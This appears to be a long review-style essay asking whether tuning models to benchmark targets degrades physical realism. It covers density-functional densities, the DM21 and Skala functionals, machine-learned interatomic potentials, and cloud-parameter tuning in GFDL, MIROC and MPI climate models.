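Medvedev and colleagues published a response to Kepp in *Science*. Sim and colleagues praise it as a summary of the case for deriving functionals from theory. They see practical support for that case in the success of SCAN, a functional that Sun, Perdew and Adrienn Ruzsinszky built from constraints. They add that an argument for designing functionals this way does not establish how to measure the error in a density. So one can agree with Medvedev and colleagues about how to build functionals and still doubt their ranking.

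Kurt Brorsen and colleagues (2017) compared molecules' atomisation energy errors with errors in the electron density between bonded atoms. The atomisation energy is the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms. According to Sim and colleagues, they reached much the same conclusion as Kepp, that the two kinds of error are largely unrelated. If there is no correlation, better energies do not mean worse densities, but chemists also lose their reason to think that a functional with better energies is closer to the exact one.

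Ying Wang, Truhlar and their co-authors re-examined neon, Ne⁶⁺ and Ne⁸⁺, focusing on the basis set, the collection of simple mathematical functions from which a program builds its orbitals. A larger set can represent finer detail. Medvedev and colleagues had used a very large one, and Wang's team argued that the Minnesota functionals rank better with a smaller set of the kind that chemists normally use. Sim and colleagues call this "heresy" by the standards of quantum chemistry, because it means preferring a less complete calculation to a more complete one. The argument is reasonable for everyday practice, but a smaller set may be unable to represent the wiggles in a density, which would hide a defect in the functional without removing it.

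### Why a density error has no single size

An energy is one number, so its error is one number too. A density has a value at every point in space, and someone has to decide how to combine infinitely many small errors into one. A common choice is to square the error at each point and add up the results:

∫ (ñ(r) − n(r))² d³r,

where n is the exact density and ñ the approximate one. But one could also add up the errors without squaring them, or compare slopes, or compare only the regions where chemical bonds form.

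Whether we compare densities, gradients or Laplacians can change which functional ranks higher. Suppose that along some line one functional's density is wrong by 0.10 sin x and another's by 0.04 sin 4x. The second functional has the more accurate density, since its error is less than half as large. But that error oscillates four times as fast, which makes the second functional's gradient and Laplacian less accurate. The slope of its error reaches 0.16, against 0.10 for the first functional, and the second derivative reaches 0.64, against 0.10.

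Something like this happens in the helium atom. Crisostomo and colleagues plotted the errors of PBE and M06 at each distance from the nucleus. M06 has the smaller total error, whether the total is of absolute errors or of squared errors. But its error has one more oscillation than PBE's, so they expect that PBE might do better on a measure based on derivatives. Two of the three measures that Medvedev and colleagues used are based on derivatives.

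Sim and colleagues took the argument further with a deliberately silly measure. M11's density for helium crosses the exact density at six distances from the nucleus, so if only the errors at those distances count, M11 has zero error and beats the other 127 functionals. Choosing PBE's crossing points instead would make PBE the winner. Crisostomo and colleagues, who repeat the trick with M06, concede that it is a little specious, because such a measure can be zero for a wrong density and so is not a proper distance between densities. The helium comparison is better evidence because it relies only on measures that someone might reasonably choose.

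Sim and colleagues use Thomas–Fermi theory, the crude ancestor of modern density functional theory, to argue against judging densities by their gradients and Laplacians, even though many functionals take these as inputs and a density with bad gradients therefore feeds bad inputs into the next step. Elliott Lieb and Barry Simon proved in the 1970s that the theory's relative error in the energy shrinks to zero in a certain limit of very many electrons. Yet the theory never reproduces the oscillations that electron shells produce in the density, and these become more rapid as the limit approaches. A measure that penalises missing oscillations would therefore give the theory a poor score even as its relative energy error approaches zero.

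### Splitting the energy error in two

Sim and colleagues propose measuring a density error by its effect on the energy. Ideally, one would put the approximate density into the exact functional and see how far the energy rises above its minimum. Near the minimum, this rise grows with the square of the density error, so halving a small error cuts the rise to about a quarter. This is one reason most density errors hardly affect the energy.

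Nobody can do this for ordinary molecules, because it is harder than solving the original problem exactly. Sim and colleagues therefore use the approximate functional, Ẽ, in place of the exact one. The total error in a calculated energy is Ẽ[ñ] − E[n], and it splits into two parts:

functional error = Ẽ[n] − E[n]

density-driven error = Ẽ[ñ] − Ẽ[n].

The functional error is the error in the energy that the approximate functional gives for the exact density. The density-driven error is the further change in energy when the functional uses its own density instead. For the total energy of one system, the density-driven error can never be positive, because the functional's own density is by definition the one that gives it the lowest energy.

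PBE's total energy error for a hydrogen atom is 0.0 kcal/mol because its functional error of +0.4 and its density-driven error of −0.4 cancel. Sim and colleagues call the cancellation accidental. It can't result from fitting to molecules, because nobody fitted PBE to them. In his preprint, Kepp had suggested measuring a functional's "exactness" by multiplying its energy error by its density error. For hydrogen, that product would be about zero, so PBE would look exact despite its two underlying errors.

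They did the same for three other small systems and three other functionals. Each cell of this table gives the functional error and then the density-driven error, in kcal/mol.

| System | PBE | PBE0 | M06 | MN15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | +0.4, −0.4 | −0.7, −0.2 | +0.3, −0.4 | +2.0, −1.7 |
| He⁺ | +4.3, −0.4 | +2.3, −0.2 | +0.6, −0.3 | −2.0, −1.8 |
| He | +7.5, −0.7 | +7.5, −2.1 | −1.8, −2.3 | −7.1, −3.9 |
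| H⁻ | −1.1, −5.4 | +4.3, −5.7 | +4.0, −5.9 | +2.8, −5.0 |

Sim and colleagues conclude that this measure gives no evidence that fitted functionals have larger density errors. The M06 column supports this conclusion, since its density-driven errors are close to those of PBE0, which comes from theory. But in the MN15 column, the density-driven error is more than four times PBE's for H and He⁺, and more than five times PBE's for helium. Sim and colleagues mention MN15 as an exception for helium but leave it out of their general conclusion.

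They regard errors below 2 kcal/mol as too small to mean anything, and only MN15's value for helium clearly exceeds that. Chemists also care mostly about differences in energy. Part of MN15's density-driven error cancels in the energy needed to remove one electron from helium, leaving 2.1 kcal/mol, compared with 1.9 for PBE0 and 0.3 for PBE. For H⁻, where every functional does badly, MN15 has the smallest density-driven error of the four.

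The comparison is also weakened by measuring each functional's density-driven error with that same functional. A functional whose energy rises steeply around its minimum will seem to have a worse density than one whose energy rises gently, even if the two densities are equally far from the exact one. Some of MN15's −3.9 may come from this. The table therefore can't prove that MN15's densities are worse than PBE's, and it certainly can't show that fitted functionals are no worse in general.

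### When the density matters for chemistry

For the 14 atoms and ions, the density errors make almost no difference to the energies. In *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), Kepp evaluated several functionals on each other's densities. On these ions, the swaps changed the double ionisation energies by less than 4 kJ/mol (about 1 kcal/mol).

Sim and colleagues thought this test could miss problems elsewhere, because ordinary functionals tend to spread electrons out too much. Swapping one such density for another therefore changes little. Hartree–Fock theory instead concentrates electrons too tightly, so Sim and colleagues evaluated each functional on a Hartree–Fock density and on the density of the simplest functional, which spreads electrons out the most. If the two energies differed by more than 2 kcal/mol, they called the calculation abnormal. For the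 double ionisations they tested, the difference was at most about 0.8 kcal/mol, so they agree with Kepp about the ions.

Most ordinary reaction energies are normal too. But many reaction barriers, which control how fast reactions go, are abnormal, as are negative ions, stretched bonds and some reactions of radicals. In the 2022 paper, Sim and colleagues describe a textbook reaction in which fluoride and chloride change places. The barrier is about 35 kcal/mol in one direction and 5 in the other. B3LYP underestimates the higher barrier by about 10 kcal/mol, enough to make the predicted reaction many orders of magnitude too fast, and predicts no barrier in the other direction. Evaluating B3LYP on a Hartree–Fock density reduces the first error by about 6 kcal/mol and restores the missing barrier.

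Wrong densities do matter for some chemistry, but the problem predates the 2000s, and the heavily fitted functionals are not its main source. In 2018, Sim and colleagues averaged the size of the density-driven errors over the abnormal cases, using Hartree–Fock densities as the reference. The two most heavily fitted functionals, MN15 and M06, had the lowest averages, at 4.7 and 5.3 kcal/mol, followed by B3LYP (5.4) and PBE0 (6.1). PBE had the highest, at 9.1. In a molecule of sodium chloride stretched to 10 ångströms, switching to a Hartree–Fock density shifts PBE's energy by about 28 kcal/mol and MN15's by only about 4.

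Some of MN15's accurate energies may still depend on errors cancelling. For the barrier to the reaction of methane with a chlorine atom, MN15's error is 0.3 kcal/mol on its own density and 5.6 on the Hartree–Fock density. For the reverse reaction, its error rises from 2.0 to 6.7. PBE's error on the forward barrier instead shrinks from −7.8 to −4.1. If the Hartree–Fock density is the better one here, MN15 gets these barriers right because errors in its density cancel errors in the functional. Sim and colleagues suggest that, where density-driven errors are moderate, fitted functionals may be balancing them against functional errors, "as one might expect from fitting data".

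Their own experiment with hybrids suggests how such a trade could arise. They varied the share of Hartree–Fock exchange in PBE and calculated the barrier to the reaction of a hydrogen atom with nitrous oxide. This barely changed the functional error but changed the density-driven error a lot. With no Hartree–Fock exchange, the total error was −8.0 kcal/mol. With the same functional evaluated on a Hartree–Fock density, it was +3.5 kcal/mol, which implies a density-driven error of about −11.5 kcal/mol.

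If a developer tunes the share until the barrier is exactly right, the density-driven error has to end up at about −3.5, because the functional error stays at about +3.5. The density is then much better than it was before tuning, but it is still wrong, and correcting it further would make the barrier less accurate. The same thing happened to the sum A + B when B started far from its true value.

All of this assumes that the Hartree–Fock density is a good stand-in for the exact one, which is now in doubt for barriers. Using Hartree–Fock densities is a popular correction, but Kanungo, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Unconventional Error Cancellation Explains the Success of Hartree-Fock Density Functional Theory*, attribute the improved barriers to a cancellation of errors. If they are right, a Hartree–Fock density can improve a barrier without being more accurate, and MN15's apparent trade is hard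 to interpret. Perdew, who helped start the dispute over densities, co-wrote the paper.

### Where the dispute stands

In *A step toward density benchmarking*, Gould (2023) tries to remove the weakness in the density-driven error by leaving out the approximate term. He adds up only T, V and U, which every functional shares, at both the approximate and the reference density, and calls the difference between the two sums the mean-field error. This error depends only on the density, so all functionals can be compared by the same measure, although it can be zero by chance for a wrong density.

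He applied it to 15 functionals and 56 small molecules and ions, each made of one carbon atom and three to five hydrogen atoms. The atoms are in random positions, so many of the shapes would never occur in a real sample, but the systems are far closer to organic chemistry than Ne⁸⁺ is. The usual distance measures largely agreed with each other, but in many cases they gave a small error where the mean-field error was large. Common measures may therefore miss the features of a density that affect the energy most.

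Gould also compared the mean-field error with the rest of the density-driven error, which comes from the approximate term. The two cancelled nearly perfectly for almost every functional, but noticeably less well for MN15-L, a close relative of MN15. The five other functionals that he classes as empirical, including M06, behaved like the rest, so fitting to energies is evidently not enough to weaken the cancellation. Gould suggests that the errors usually cancel because functionals become popular when they work on organic molecules, especially on bonds between carbon and hydrogen.

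The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of the 2017 paper. Some Minnesota functionals, mostly from 2011 and 2012, did have worse densities than their predecessors for compact atoms and ions, at least by measures that penalise wrong gradients and curvature. For those systems, the errors were too small to matter to the energies chemists calculate. The claim that density functional theory as a whole was straying depended heavily on how many functionals one group had published and when. The evidence supports Sim and colleagues' view of fitted functionals well in the abnormal cases, but their view goes too far as a general conclusion, because MN15 stands out for the hydrogen and helium atoms and MN15-L stands out in Gould's study.

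Errors in the density that are too small to affect the energy can still matter when people use the density to calculate other properties. A molecule's dipole moment, which describes how unevenly charge is spread over it, depends directly on the density. Sim and colleagues accept that someone calculating the magnetic shifts seen in nuclear magnetic resonance might care about the density right at a nucleus, whatever its effect on the energy.

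The cause remains unproven because the functionals with poor densities also differ from the others in their mathematical form, their number of parameters, the molecules used to fit them and who designed them. A cleaner test would fit one flexible formula twice, once to energies alone and once to energies and densities together, and compare the results on new systems. None of these studies did that. Density tests of any kind are still scarce, and Gould remarks that he has seen fewer papers on benchmarking densities than there are test sets in a single large collection for energies.

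## Do machine-learned models of molecules and materials repeat the problem?

The fitted functionals in that dispute have dozens of parameters at most, while a neural-network functional can have hundreds of thousands. If fitting a flexible formula to energies tends to make the density less accurate, the effect should be clearest in machine-learned functionals.

DM21, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, was an early and much-discussed example. Its network takes 11 numbers at each point in space, including the density, the size of the density's gradient and local values of the Hartree–Fock exchange energy (*On the practical applicability of modern DFT functionals for chemical computations*, 2025). DeepMind trained the network on thousands of molecular systems and on simple systems with fractional charges and spins (*Machine learning and density functional theory*, 2022). The developers evaluated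 the energies on approximate densities without running the self-consistent loop, so the training did not use the densities that DM21 produces.

DM21 did very well on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 test sets that chemists treat as the standard benchmark for functionals. Its average error was 1.5 kcal/mol, against 3.6 for SCAN. Critics soon questioned whether it had learned anything general. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for machine learning in quantum chemistry, they found that about half of one key test set overlapped with the training set, so good results on it might reflect memorisation. DeepMind's team disputed this reading, and a later review, *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), says the overlap between DM21's training and test data seems small. Even if overlap inflated DM21's score, it would not have made the functional worse.

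Other complaints concern DM21's slopes. Programs find a molecule's stable shape by following the slope of the energy with respect to the positions of the nuclei. With DM21, this slope oscillates, and *Position* reports that this makes some searches fail, particularly those that start far from the stable shape. The self-consistent loop instead uses the slope with respect to the density. For molecules containing transition metals, *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) reports that DM21 is about as accurate as B3LYP and sometimes better, but that the loop has trouble converging. GMTKN55 wouldn't reveal either fault because it supplies the shapes in advance and leaves out transition metals. Both are real defects in unscored properties, but this evidence doesn't establish that fitting the energies caused them.

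### Skala's energies and densities

Skala, from Microsoft Research, allows a more direct test. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it as a network with 385,217 parameters that takes the same ingredients as SCAN, such as the density and its gradient, and learns to combine information from different points around each atom. They trained the current (2026) version on about 400,000 energy differences, many of them atomisation energies, calculated with methods far more accurate than density functional theory. The training targets include no densities.

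Training had two stages. For the first million steps, the program gave the network a fixed density for each molecule, calculated with B3LYP, and adjusted the parameters to bring the energies closer to the reference values. With fixed densities, the program didn't have to run the self-consistent loop for every example. The network also didn't have to train on the terrible densities that an untrained functional produces. Luise and colleagues feared that a network trained on those would learn to offset density-driven errors with functional errors.

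Training on fixed B3LYP densities creates a milder form of the same problem. The exact functional would give B3LYP's slightly wrong density an energy slightly above the true one, but training rewards the network for giving that density the true energy. The difference is tiny for most molecules.

During this stage, once Skala beat the best conventional functional on one category of energies, the program also shifted its effort towards categories where Skala was still behind. Luise and colleagues explain that fitting a category beyond that point would risk fitting noise in the reference energies.

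In the second stage, which lasted 20,000 steps, Skala was trained on densities produced by running the self-consistent loop with Skala itself. A small change in the parameters shifts such a density, but the energy is at a minimum there, so the shift has no first-order effect on the energy. The program can therefore ignore the shift, and each step takes much less computation. Ignoring it also means that training never pushes the density directly towards a better one, so any improvement in the density is a by-product of fitting energies.

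To see whether it did, Luise and colleagues tracked the dipole moments of 151 small molecules, for which accurate values exist. For roughly the first 2,000 steps, the loop often failed to converge, and their curves include only the molecules for which it converged. After that, every calculation converged, and the errors in the energies and dipoles fell together. If the energies had improved because errors cancelled out, we would expect the dipoles to get worse.

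This evidence is better than a comparison of functionals by date because it follows a single model. But it covers only the last 2% of the training steps, after the network had done most of its learning about energies. The developers also monitored the dipoles during training. If they used them to choose the settings or the length of the second stage, the dipoles were no longer entirely unscored.

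They also compared the finished functional with seven conventional ones. The energy error in this table is WTMAD-2, an average over GMTKN55 weighted to stop reactions with large energies from dominating. The dipole error is a root-mean-square percentage, adjusted so that molecules with almost no dipole moment don't dominate.

| Functional | Energy error (kcal/mol) | Dipole error (%) |
|---|---|---|
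| Skala | 2.80 | 4.43 |
| ωB97M-V | 3.23 | 5.84 |
| ωB97X-V | 3.96 | 5.18 |
| M06-2X | 4.83 | 7.73 |
| B97M-V | 5.56 | 11.54 |
| B3LYP | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| r²SCAN | 7.25 | 8.95 |
| revPBE | 8.35 | 11.79 |

Skala has the lowest error on both measures. In 24 of the 28 possible pairs of functionals, the same functional has the lower error on both. Some of this agreement probably comes from Hartree–Fock exchange, which tends to reduce both errors. The four functionals that include it (the two ωB97 functionals, M06-2X and B3LYP) all give more accurate dipoles than the three other conventional ones.

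The exceptions look more like the old problem. B97M-V gives better energies than r²SCAN but worse dipoles. Both use the same kinds of ingredients, but B97M-V's developers fitted it to molecular energies, whereas r²SCAN, a smoother revision of SCAN, comes from theoretical constraints. A few very bad cases account for part of the gap in dipole errors, since B97M-V's largest error is 67.7% and r²SCAN's is 32.3%. B97M-V's plain average error is also higher, at 7.2% against 6.1%. B97M-V and M06-2X both give better energies but worse dipoles than B3LYP, and the same is true of ωB97M-V compared with ωB97X-V. In all four pairs, the functional with the better energies has more fitted parameters.

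So flexibility may well have made B97M-V's densities less accurate. But Skala is thousands of times more flexible and has less than half B97M-V's dipole error. The most likely explanation is the data, because training on 400,000 varied energies makes it much harder for a network to be right for the wrong reasons than training on the smaller sets behind earlier functionals. Luise and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. They trained five copies of the network, differing only in random seed, on each of three increasingly varied datasets. With more varied data, the average energy error fell and the copies agreed more closely with each other. They did not report how the dipoles changed from one dataset to the next, which would have been a more direct test.

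A dipole moment is a crude summary of an electron density. It measures how far the centre of the electrons' charge lies from that of the nuclei, so errors on opposite sides of a molecule can cancel. The dipole is zero, however wrong the density is, in a symmetric molecule such as nitrogen and in any closed-shell atom or ion, including all 14 that Medvedev and colleagues used. Skala's good dipoles are therefore no evidence of how well it would have done in the 2017 comparison. Luise and colleagues, half of whom have applied for a patent on the model, also ran all these tests themselves.

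### Molecular shapes and a learned constraint

Skala's accurate energies did not at first come with accurate molecular shapes. When Luise and colleagues trained it only on molecules at their stable shapes and along reaction paths, the shapes it predicted were no more accurate than those from functionals of PBE's class. They then added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules, with the energy needed to distort each one, and Skala's bond lengths and angles became at least as accurate as those of the best hybrids on most of the tests. The original data contained little about how the energy changes when a molecule is slightly squeezed or stretched, and the network had not learned this from the rest of the data.

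Luise and colleagues also checked whether Skala obeys a law they had not built into it. Real electrons repel each other, and moving to keep apart gives them more kinetic energy than imaginary non-interacting electrons would have at the same density. This extra energy, called the kinetic correlation energy, is part of the exchange-correlation energy and should be positive. A network trained on atomisation energies alone largely violated this law for the atoms they tested. The network trained on the full data satisfied it, with values close to those from accurate calculations.

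An atomisation energy is the difference between the energy of a molecule and that of its separate atoms. A functional can get this difference right even if it makes the same error in both energies. The full data also include the total energies of atoms and the energies needed to remove up to three electrons from them, which constrain such errors much more tightly. So the law may have emerged because the data covered a wider range of chemistry, or because they included atoms, which were also used to check the law. Testing the law in molecules, or training a version without the atomic data, would help to separate the two explanations.

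As Luise and colleagues point out, the law does not strictly apply to Skala, because its calculations divide the energy between the kinetic and exchange-correlation terms more freely than the standard theory does. A negative value would therefore have been a warning sign, but not proof of an error. Some of Skala's good behaviour also comes from constraints that Luise and colleagues did build in, including a lower bound on the exchange-correlation energy.

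### Skala outside its training data

Skala gives similar results in other software. In *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange—Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC*, Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Microsoft, ran it in CP2K, a widely used simulation program, on 100 reactions drawn from GMTKN55. The average error was 1.255 kcal/mol, compared with 1.243 in the reference software. This test mainly confirms that the two programs compute the same thing. Skala was only slightly better than PBE on the relative energies of eight arrangements of six water molecules, with an average error of 5.44 kcal/mol against 6.10. The errors did not shrink steadily with a larger basis set, which the team took as a sign that errors in the basis set and the functional were partly cancelling.

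Crystals are a harder test, because Skala learned only from atoms and molecules. In *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) applied it to solids without retraining. They first calculated how strongly molecules bind in crystals of carbon dioxide, ammonia and urea, keeping the atoms at fixed positions. The average error was 1.54 kJ/mol, or about 0.4 kcal/mol, relative to a very accurate quantum simulation method. For 13 forms of ice it was 1.16 kJ/mol. These low errors required a large basis set, and with a smaller one the error for ice was 21.35 kJ/mol.

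But when the team used Skala to calculate the equilibrium sizes of ten simpler solids, such as diamond, silicon and lithium chloride, every one came out too small. In the calculations that treated all the electrons explicitly, the spacing of the repeating units was off by 0.073 ångströms on average, and by about 3% for lithium chloride. All ten solids also came out too stiff, but this may be partly the same error, because compressing a solid makes it stiffer.

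Skala did well on band gaps, the energies needed to free an electron to move through a solid. Its average error for 15 materials was 0.43 eV, close to B3LYP's 0.41 eV and far below PBE's 1.18 eV. ωB97M-V has the second-best energies in the table above, but a close relative of it had a band-gap error of 3.49 eV, so a functional's score on molecules is evidently a poor guide to its band gaps.

Pototschnig and colleagues suspect that the lack of solids in the training data contributes to the shrinkage, along with the basis set, the treatment of inner electrons and the separate correction for weak long-range attraction. The shrinkage looks like a failure to generalise. Showing that optimisation caused it would require an earlier version of Skala that predicted molecular energies less accurately but got the solids' sizes right.

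### Potentials that leave out the electrons

Even Skala has to calculate an electron density for every arrangement of the nuclei. A learned interatomic potential predicts the energy and the force on each atom directly from the atoms' positions, without modelling the electrons. This makes it fast enough to simulate thousands of atoms over millions of steps. It is usually trained on a large collection of density functional calculations, so it inherits the errors of the functional used in them.

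Developers usually rank machine-learned potentials by their average errors in energy and force on structures held out of training. But users want to know how a crystal vibrates, how fast ions move through a battery material or how well a solid conducts heat. These properties depend on features of the energy that the two averages hardly measure.

The energy of a molecule or material is like a landscape, with one height for every arrangement of the atoms. The force is the downhill slope. The curvature, or the rate at which the slope changes, sets the frequencies of vibrations and the stiffness of a solid. A model can predict the energy and force almost correctly at every tested arrangement and still get the curvature wrong.

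Suppose an atom on a spring has energy ½kx², where x is its distance from rest in ångströms and k is 10 eV per square ångström, but a model has learned k = 8. If the test structures have x = 0.02, the model's energy is wrong by 0.0004 eV and its force by 0.04 eV per ångström, which look like small errors. But the frequency depends on the square root of k, so the predicted frequency is about 11% too low. If the atom has to move 0.5 ångströms to hop to another site, the predicted energy needed is 1.0 eV instead of 1.25. At room temperature, the predicted hopping rate would be more than 10,000 times too high.

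In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in three general-purpose potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. When tested on surfaces, defects, vibrations and the barriers that migrating ions must cross, all three tended to underestimate energies and forces because their energy landscapes curved too gently. Deng and colleagues traced this to training data that came mostly from atoms near their resting positions. A held-out test set drawn from the same data would have the same bias, so a model could score well on it despite this error. Because the error was systematic, even one additional training example could correct much of it.

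This is a gap in the data, and it does not imply that lowering the energy and force errors made the models softer. Skala needed its distorted molecules for a similar reason.

Small ripples in the energy landscape can also make the curvature wrong. A ripple of 0.0005 eV that repeats every 0.1 ångströms changes the force by up to about 0.03 eV per ångström, but it changes the curvature by up to 2 eV per square ångström, a fifth of the spring's true curvature. The ripple would barely change the average energy error.

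### Simulations that break down

A simulation calculates the forces, moves every atom a tiny distance and repeats. Each step starts from the positions the last one produced, so errors can compound. A small error may push two atoms slightly too close together. If the training data contained no atoms that close, the next force may be badly wrong, and the structure can fall apart within a few more steps. This failure will not show up on the test set, because its structures come from simulations that ran correctly.

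In *Forces are not Enough* (2022), Fu and colleagues simulated water, small organic molecules, a short peptide and a solid with a range of learned potentials, and compared the results with the potentials' force errors. A low force error was not a reliable sign of a good simulation, and some models with accurate forces produced unstable simulations. They identified stability as the property that most needed to improve. The comparison does not show whether reducing a model's force error makes its simulations worse.

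Stronger evidence of a trade-off comes from how some models calculate forces. The traditional method is to calculate the energy and derive the forces from its slope. This guarantees that the forces conserve energy, so an atom that moves around a closed loop gains no energy overall. Other models output the forces directly. This is faster, and its supporters argue that it gives more accuracy for the same amount of computing, but it doesn't guarantee energy conservation.

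The effect of a very small force error can build up over a simulation. Suppose an atom circles its resting position at a distance of 0.1 ångströms, and the model adds a false force of 0.001 eV per ångström along its direction of travel. Few benchmarks would detect an error that small. Each circuit adds about 0.0006 eV to the atom's energy, and an atom that completes ten circuits per picosecond makes 10,000 in a nanosecond. Even if the circle stayed the same size, the atom would gain more than 6 eV, enough to break most chemical bonds. Real errors vary in direction and partly cancel, so this is close to the worst case.

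In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) found several such problems in models that predict forces directly. Searches for stable structures no longer had a well-defined end point, and simulations became unstable in various ways. Removing surplus heat artificially may distort the motion of the atoms. They concluded that energy conservation is hard to learn from data and that violations are hard to correct afterwards. They suggested using direct forces for speed and an energy-conserving model to keep the simulation accurate.

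Here a design choice that improves the benchmark score removes a physical guarantee, much as the fitted functionals in the 2017 dispute gave up exact constraints for flexibility. The harm comes from removing the guarantee, though, and a model that calculates forces as slopes of the energy can keep it while still reducing its force error.

### Whether newer potentials closed the gap

In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) used energy conservation as a separate test of models, running simulations to check whether the total energy stayed constant. Lower test errors went more consistently with better predictions of physical properties among the models that passed. They also identified design choices that cause models to fail, and used these findings to build a smoother model, eSEN. It had the best results at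 the time on vibrations and thermal conductivity. Thermal conductivity is hard to predict because it depends on how the curvature of the energy surface changes as the atoms move.

That result suggests the energy and force scores are useful once a model has the right physical structure. It would also explain why the connection looked so weak in earlier comparisons, which mixed smooth, conservative models with others.

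*Universal machine learning interatomic potentials are ready for phonons* (Loew, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several general-purpose potentials with about 10,000 density functional calculations of how crystals vibrate. Some potentials were highly accurate, but others were substantially wrong even though they excelled at predicting energies and forces for atoms near their resting positions. By 2025, the best potentials largely matched density functional calculations for ordinary vibrations, but users still could not identify them from energy and force errors alone.

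## Do climate and weather models lose physical realism when tuned to a target?

Climate modellers have tuned their models for decades, and most of the numbers they adjust concern clouds. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide, and solves the equations of fluid motion on that grid. Clouds and turbulence are often much smaller than a cell, so modellers use parameterisations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of everything too small for the grid (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, 2017). Each formula contains parameters, and observations often leave their values very uncertain.

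Small changes to these parameters have large effects. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre (W/m²) overall. A 5% change in that cooling, or 1 W/m², is well within the uncertainty but typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. An untuned model would therefore drift away from the real climate. In a 2014 survey, 22 of 23 modelling centres reported adjusting parameters, most often to balance the energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere.

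### Three versions of one climate model

Many settings can produce the same energy balance. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013) showed how much this matters in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, using CM3, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL). In CM3, cloud water starts turning into rain when the average droplet radius passes a threshold, normally 8.2 micrometres (µm). They built one version with a threshold of 6.0 µm (CM3w) and another with 10.6 µm (CM3c), using values from other GFDL models. They then adjusted other uncertain cloud parameters to restore the energy balance.

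The three versions had nearly indistinguishable climates for 1981–2000. But when Golaz and colleagues ran them from 1860 to 2005, CM3w warmed by 0.57 °C over the twentieth century, CM3 by 0.22 °C and CM3c hardly at all. The observed warming was 0.53 to 0.59 °C.

The difference came from aerosols, tiny particles that people add to the air, partly by burning fuel. Cloud droplets form on these particles, so polluted clouds contain more and smaller droplets. These clouds reflect more sunlight and are slower to rain, both of which cool the planet. The threshold controls how strong the second effect is. A droplet of 10.6 µm holds about 5.5 times as much water as one of 6.0 µm, so with the higher threshold, each extra droplet lets a cloud hold about 5.5 times as much additional water before it rains. The cooling from aerosols' effects on clouds differed by up to 1.2 W/m² between the versions.

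CM3w clearly matches past warming best of the three versions. In *Evaluating cloud tuning in a climate model with satellite observations*, Suzuki, Golaz and Stephens (2013) checked whether its rain was also realistic by comparing all three versions with satellite measurements of how clouds turn into rain. One satellite's radar detects drizzle and rain inside a cloud, and an instrument on another satellite estimates the size of the droplets near the cloud's top. Together, these measurements show how large the droplets are when rain begins.

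| Version | Threshold radius (µm) | Warming (°C) | Match with satellite rain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 | 0.57 | Worst |
| CM3 | 8.2 | 0.22 | Between the two |
| CM3c | 10.6 | About 0 | Best |

The ranking by rain is the exact reverse of the ranking by warming. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that the model contains compensating errors. In CM3w, rain starts too early, which makes clouds respond too weakly to pollution. Since the simulated warming is still correct, another part of the model must be cooling the planet too much or warming it too little.

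This is better evidence of harm than the history of density functionals, because the researchers changed the threshold themselves and both results followed. But the experiment had only three settings, and the researchers had to change other parameters along with the threshold. It also doesn't show that GFDL damaged its model to get a better score. GFDL did not explicitly tune CM3 to the temperature record, and the version it adopted warmed far too little, according to the study's conclusion (reproduced in Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk*, 2017).

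### Finding the second error

*A multimodel study on warm precipitation biases in global models* (Jing, Suzuki and colleagues, 2017) found that several climate models then in use produced warm rain too easily and too often, and that errors in other cloud properties partly hid the problem.

Jing and Suzuki, in *The Impact of Process-Based Warm Rain Constraints on the Aerosol Indirect Effect*, looked for the hidden error in a Japanese model, MIROC5.2. They replaced the whole formula for the onset of rain instead of adjusting thresholds. In the old formula, doubling the number of droplets at most halves the rate at which cloud water becomes rain. In the new one, it cuts the rate by a factor of about 3.5. The new formula matched the satellite data much better for clouds with small droplets, which rarely rain in reality. But the aerosols' cooling effect through clouds grew from −1.06 to −3.05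 W/m², enough to cancel roughly all the warming influence of greenhouse gases to date.

Much of that increase came from a feedback in which reduced rain washes fewer aerosols out of the air, and the remaining aerosols suppress rain further. When Jing and Suzuki switched this feedback off, the effect with the new formula weakened to −1.00 W/m². The old formula's early rain had apparently masked a feedback that was too strong.

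They argued that further tuning would not solve the problem because the model lacked some of the mechanisms that limit how clouds respond to aerosols. Michibata and Suzuki (2020), in *Reconciling Compensating Errors Between Precipitation Constraints and the Energy Budget*, then used a more detailed scheme that tracks both the amount of rain in the air and the size of the raindrops. It produced realistic rain and a realistic aerosol effect at the same time. In older schemes, as Suzuki explains, rain forms mainly when cloud droplets merge, a process that depends heavily on aerosols. In the newer scheme, falling raindrops also sweep up droplets, a process that depends much less on aerosols. A simpler scheme that tracked the amount of rain but not the size of the drops failed the satellite test. The conflict between the two targets was therefore a sign of missing physics.

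### Tuning to the warming record on purpose

Compensating errors matter most when people use a model to predict something new. Suppose greenhouse gases have so far added 3 W/m². In one model, aerosols remove 1 W/m² and the planet warms by 0.4 °C for each remaining W/m². In another, aerosols remove 2 W/m² and the planet warms by 0.8 °C for each remaining W/m². Both models give 0.8 °C of past warming. If greenhouse gases later reach 6 W/m² and aerosols stay the same, the first model gives 2.0 °C of total warming and the second gives 3.2 °C.

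Modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg corrected several programming errors in their previous climate model while developing MPI-ESM1.2 (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020, *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*). The corrections roughly doubled the model's equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide, to about 7 °C. The old errors may have been cancelling something else in the model.

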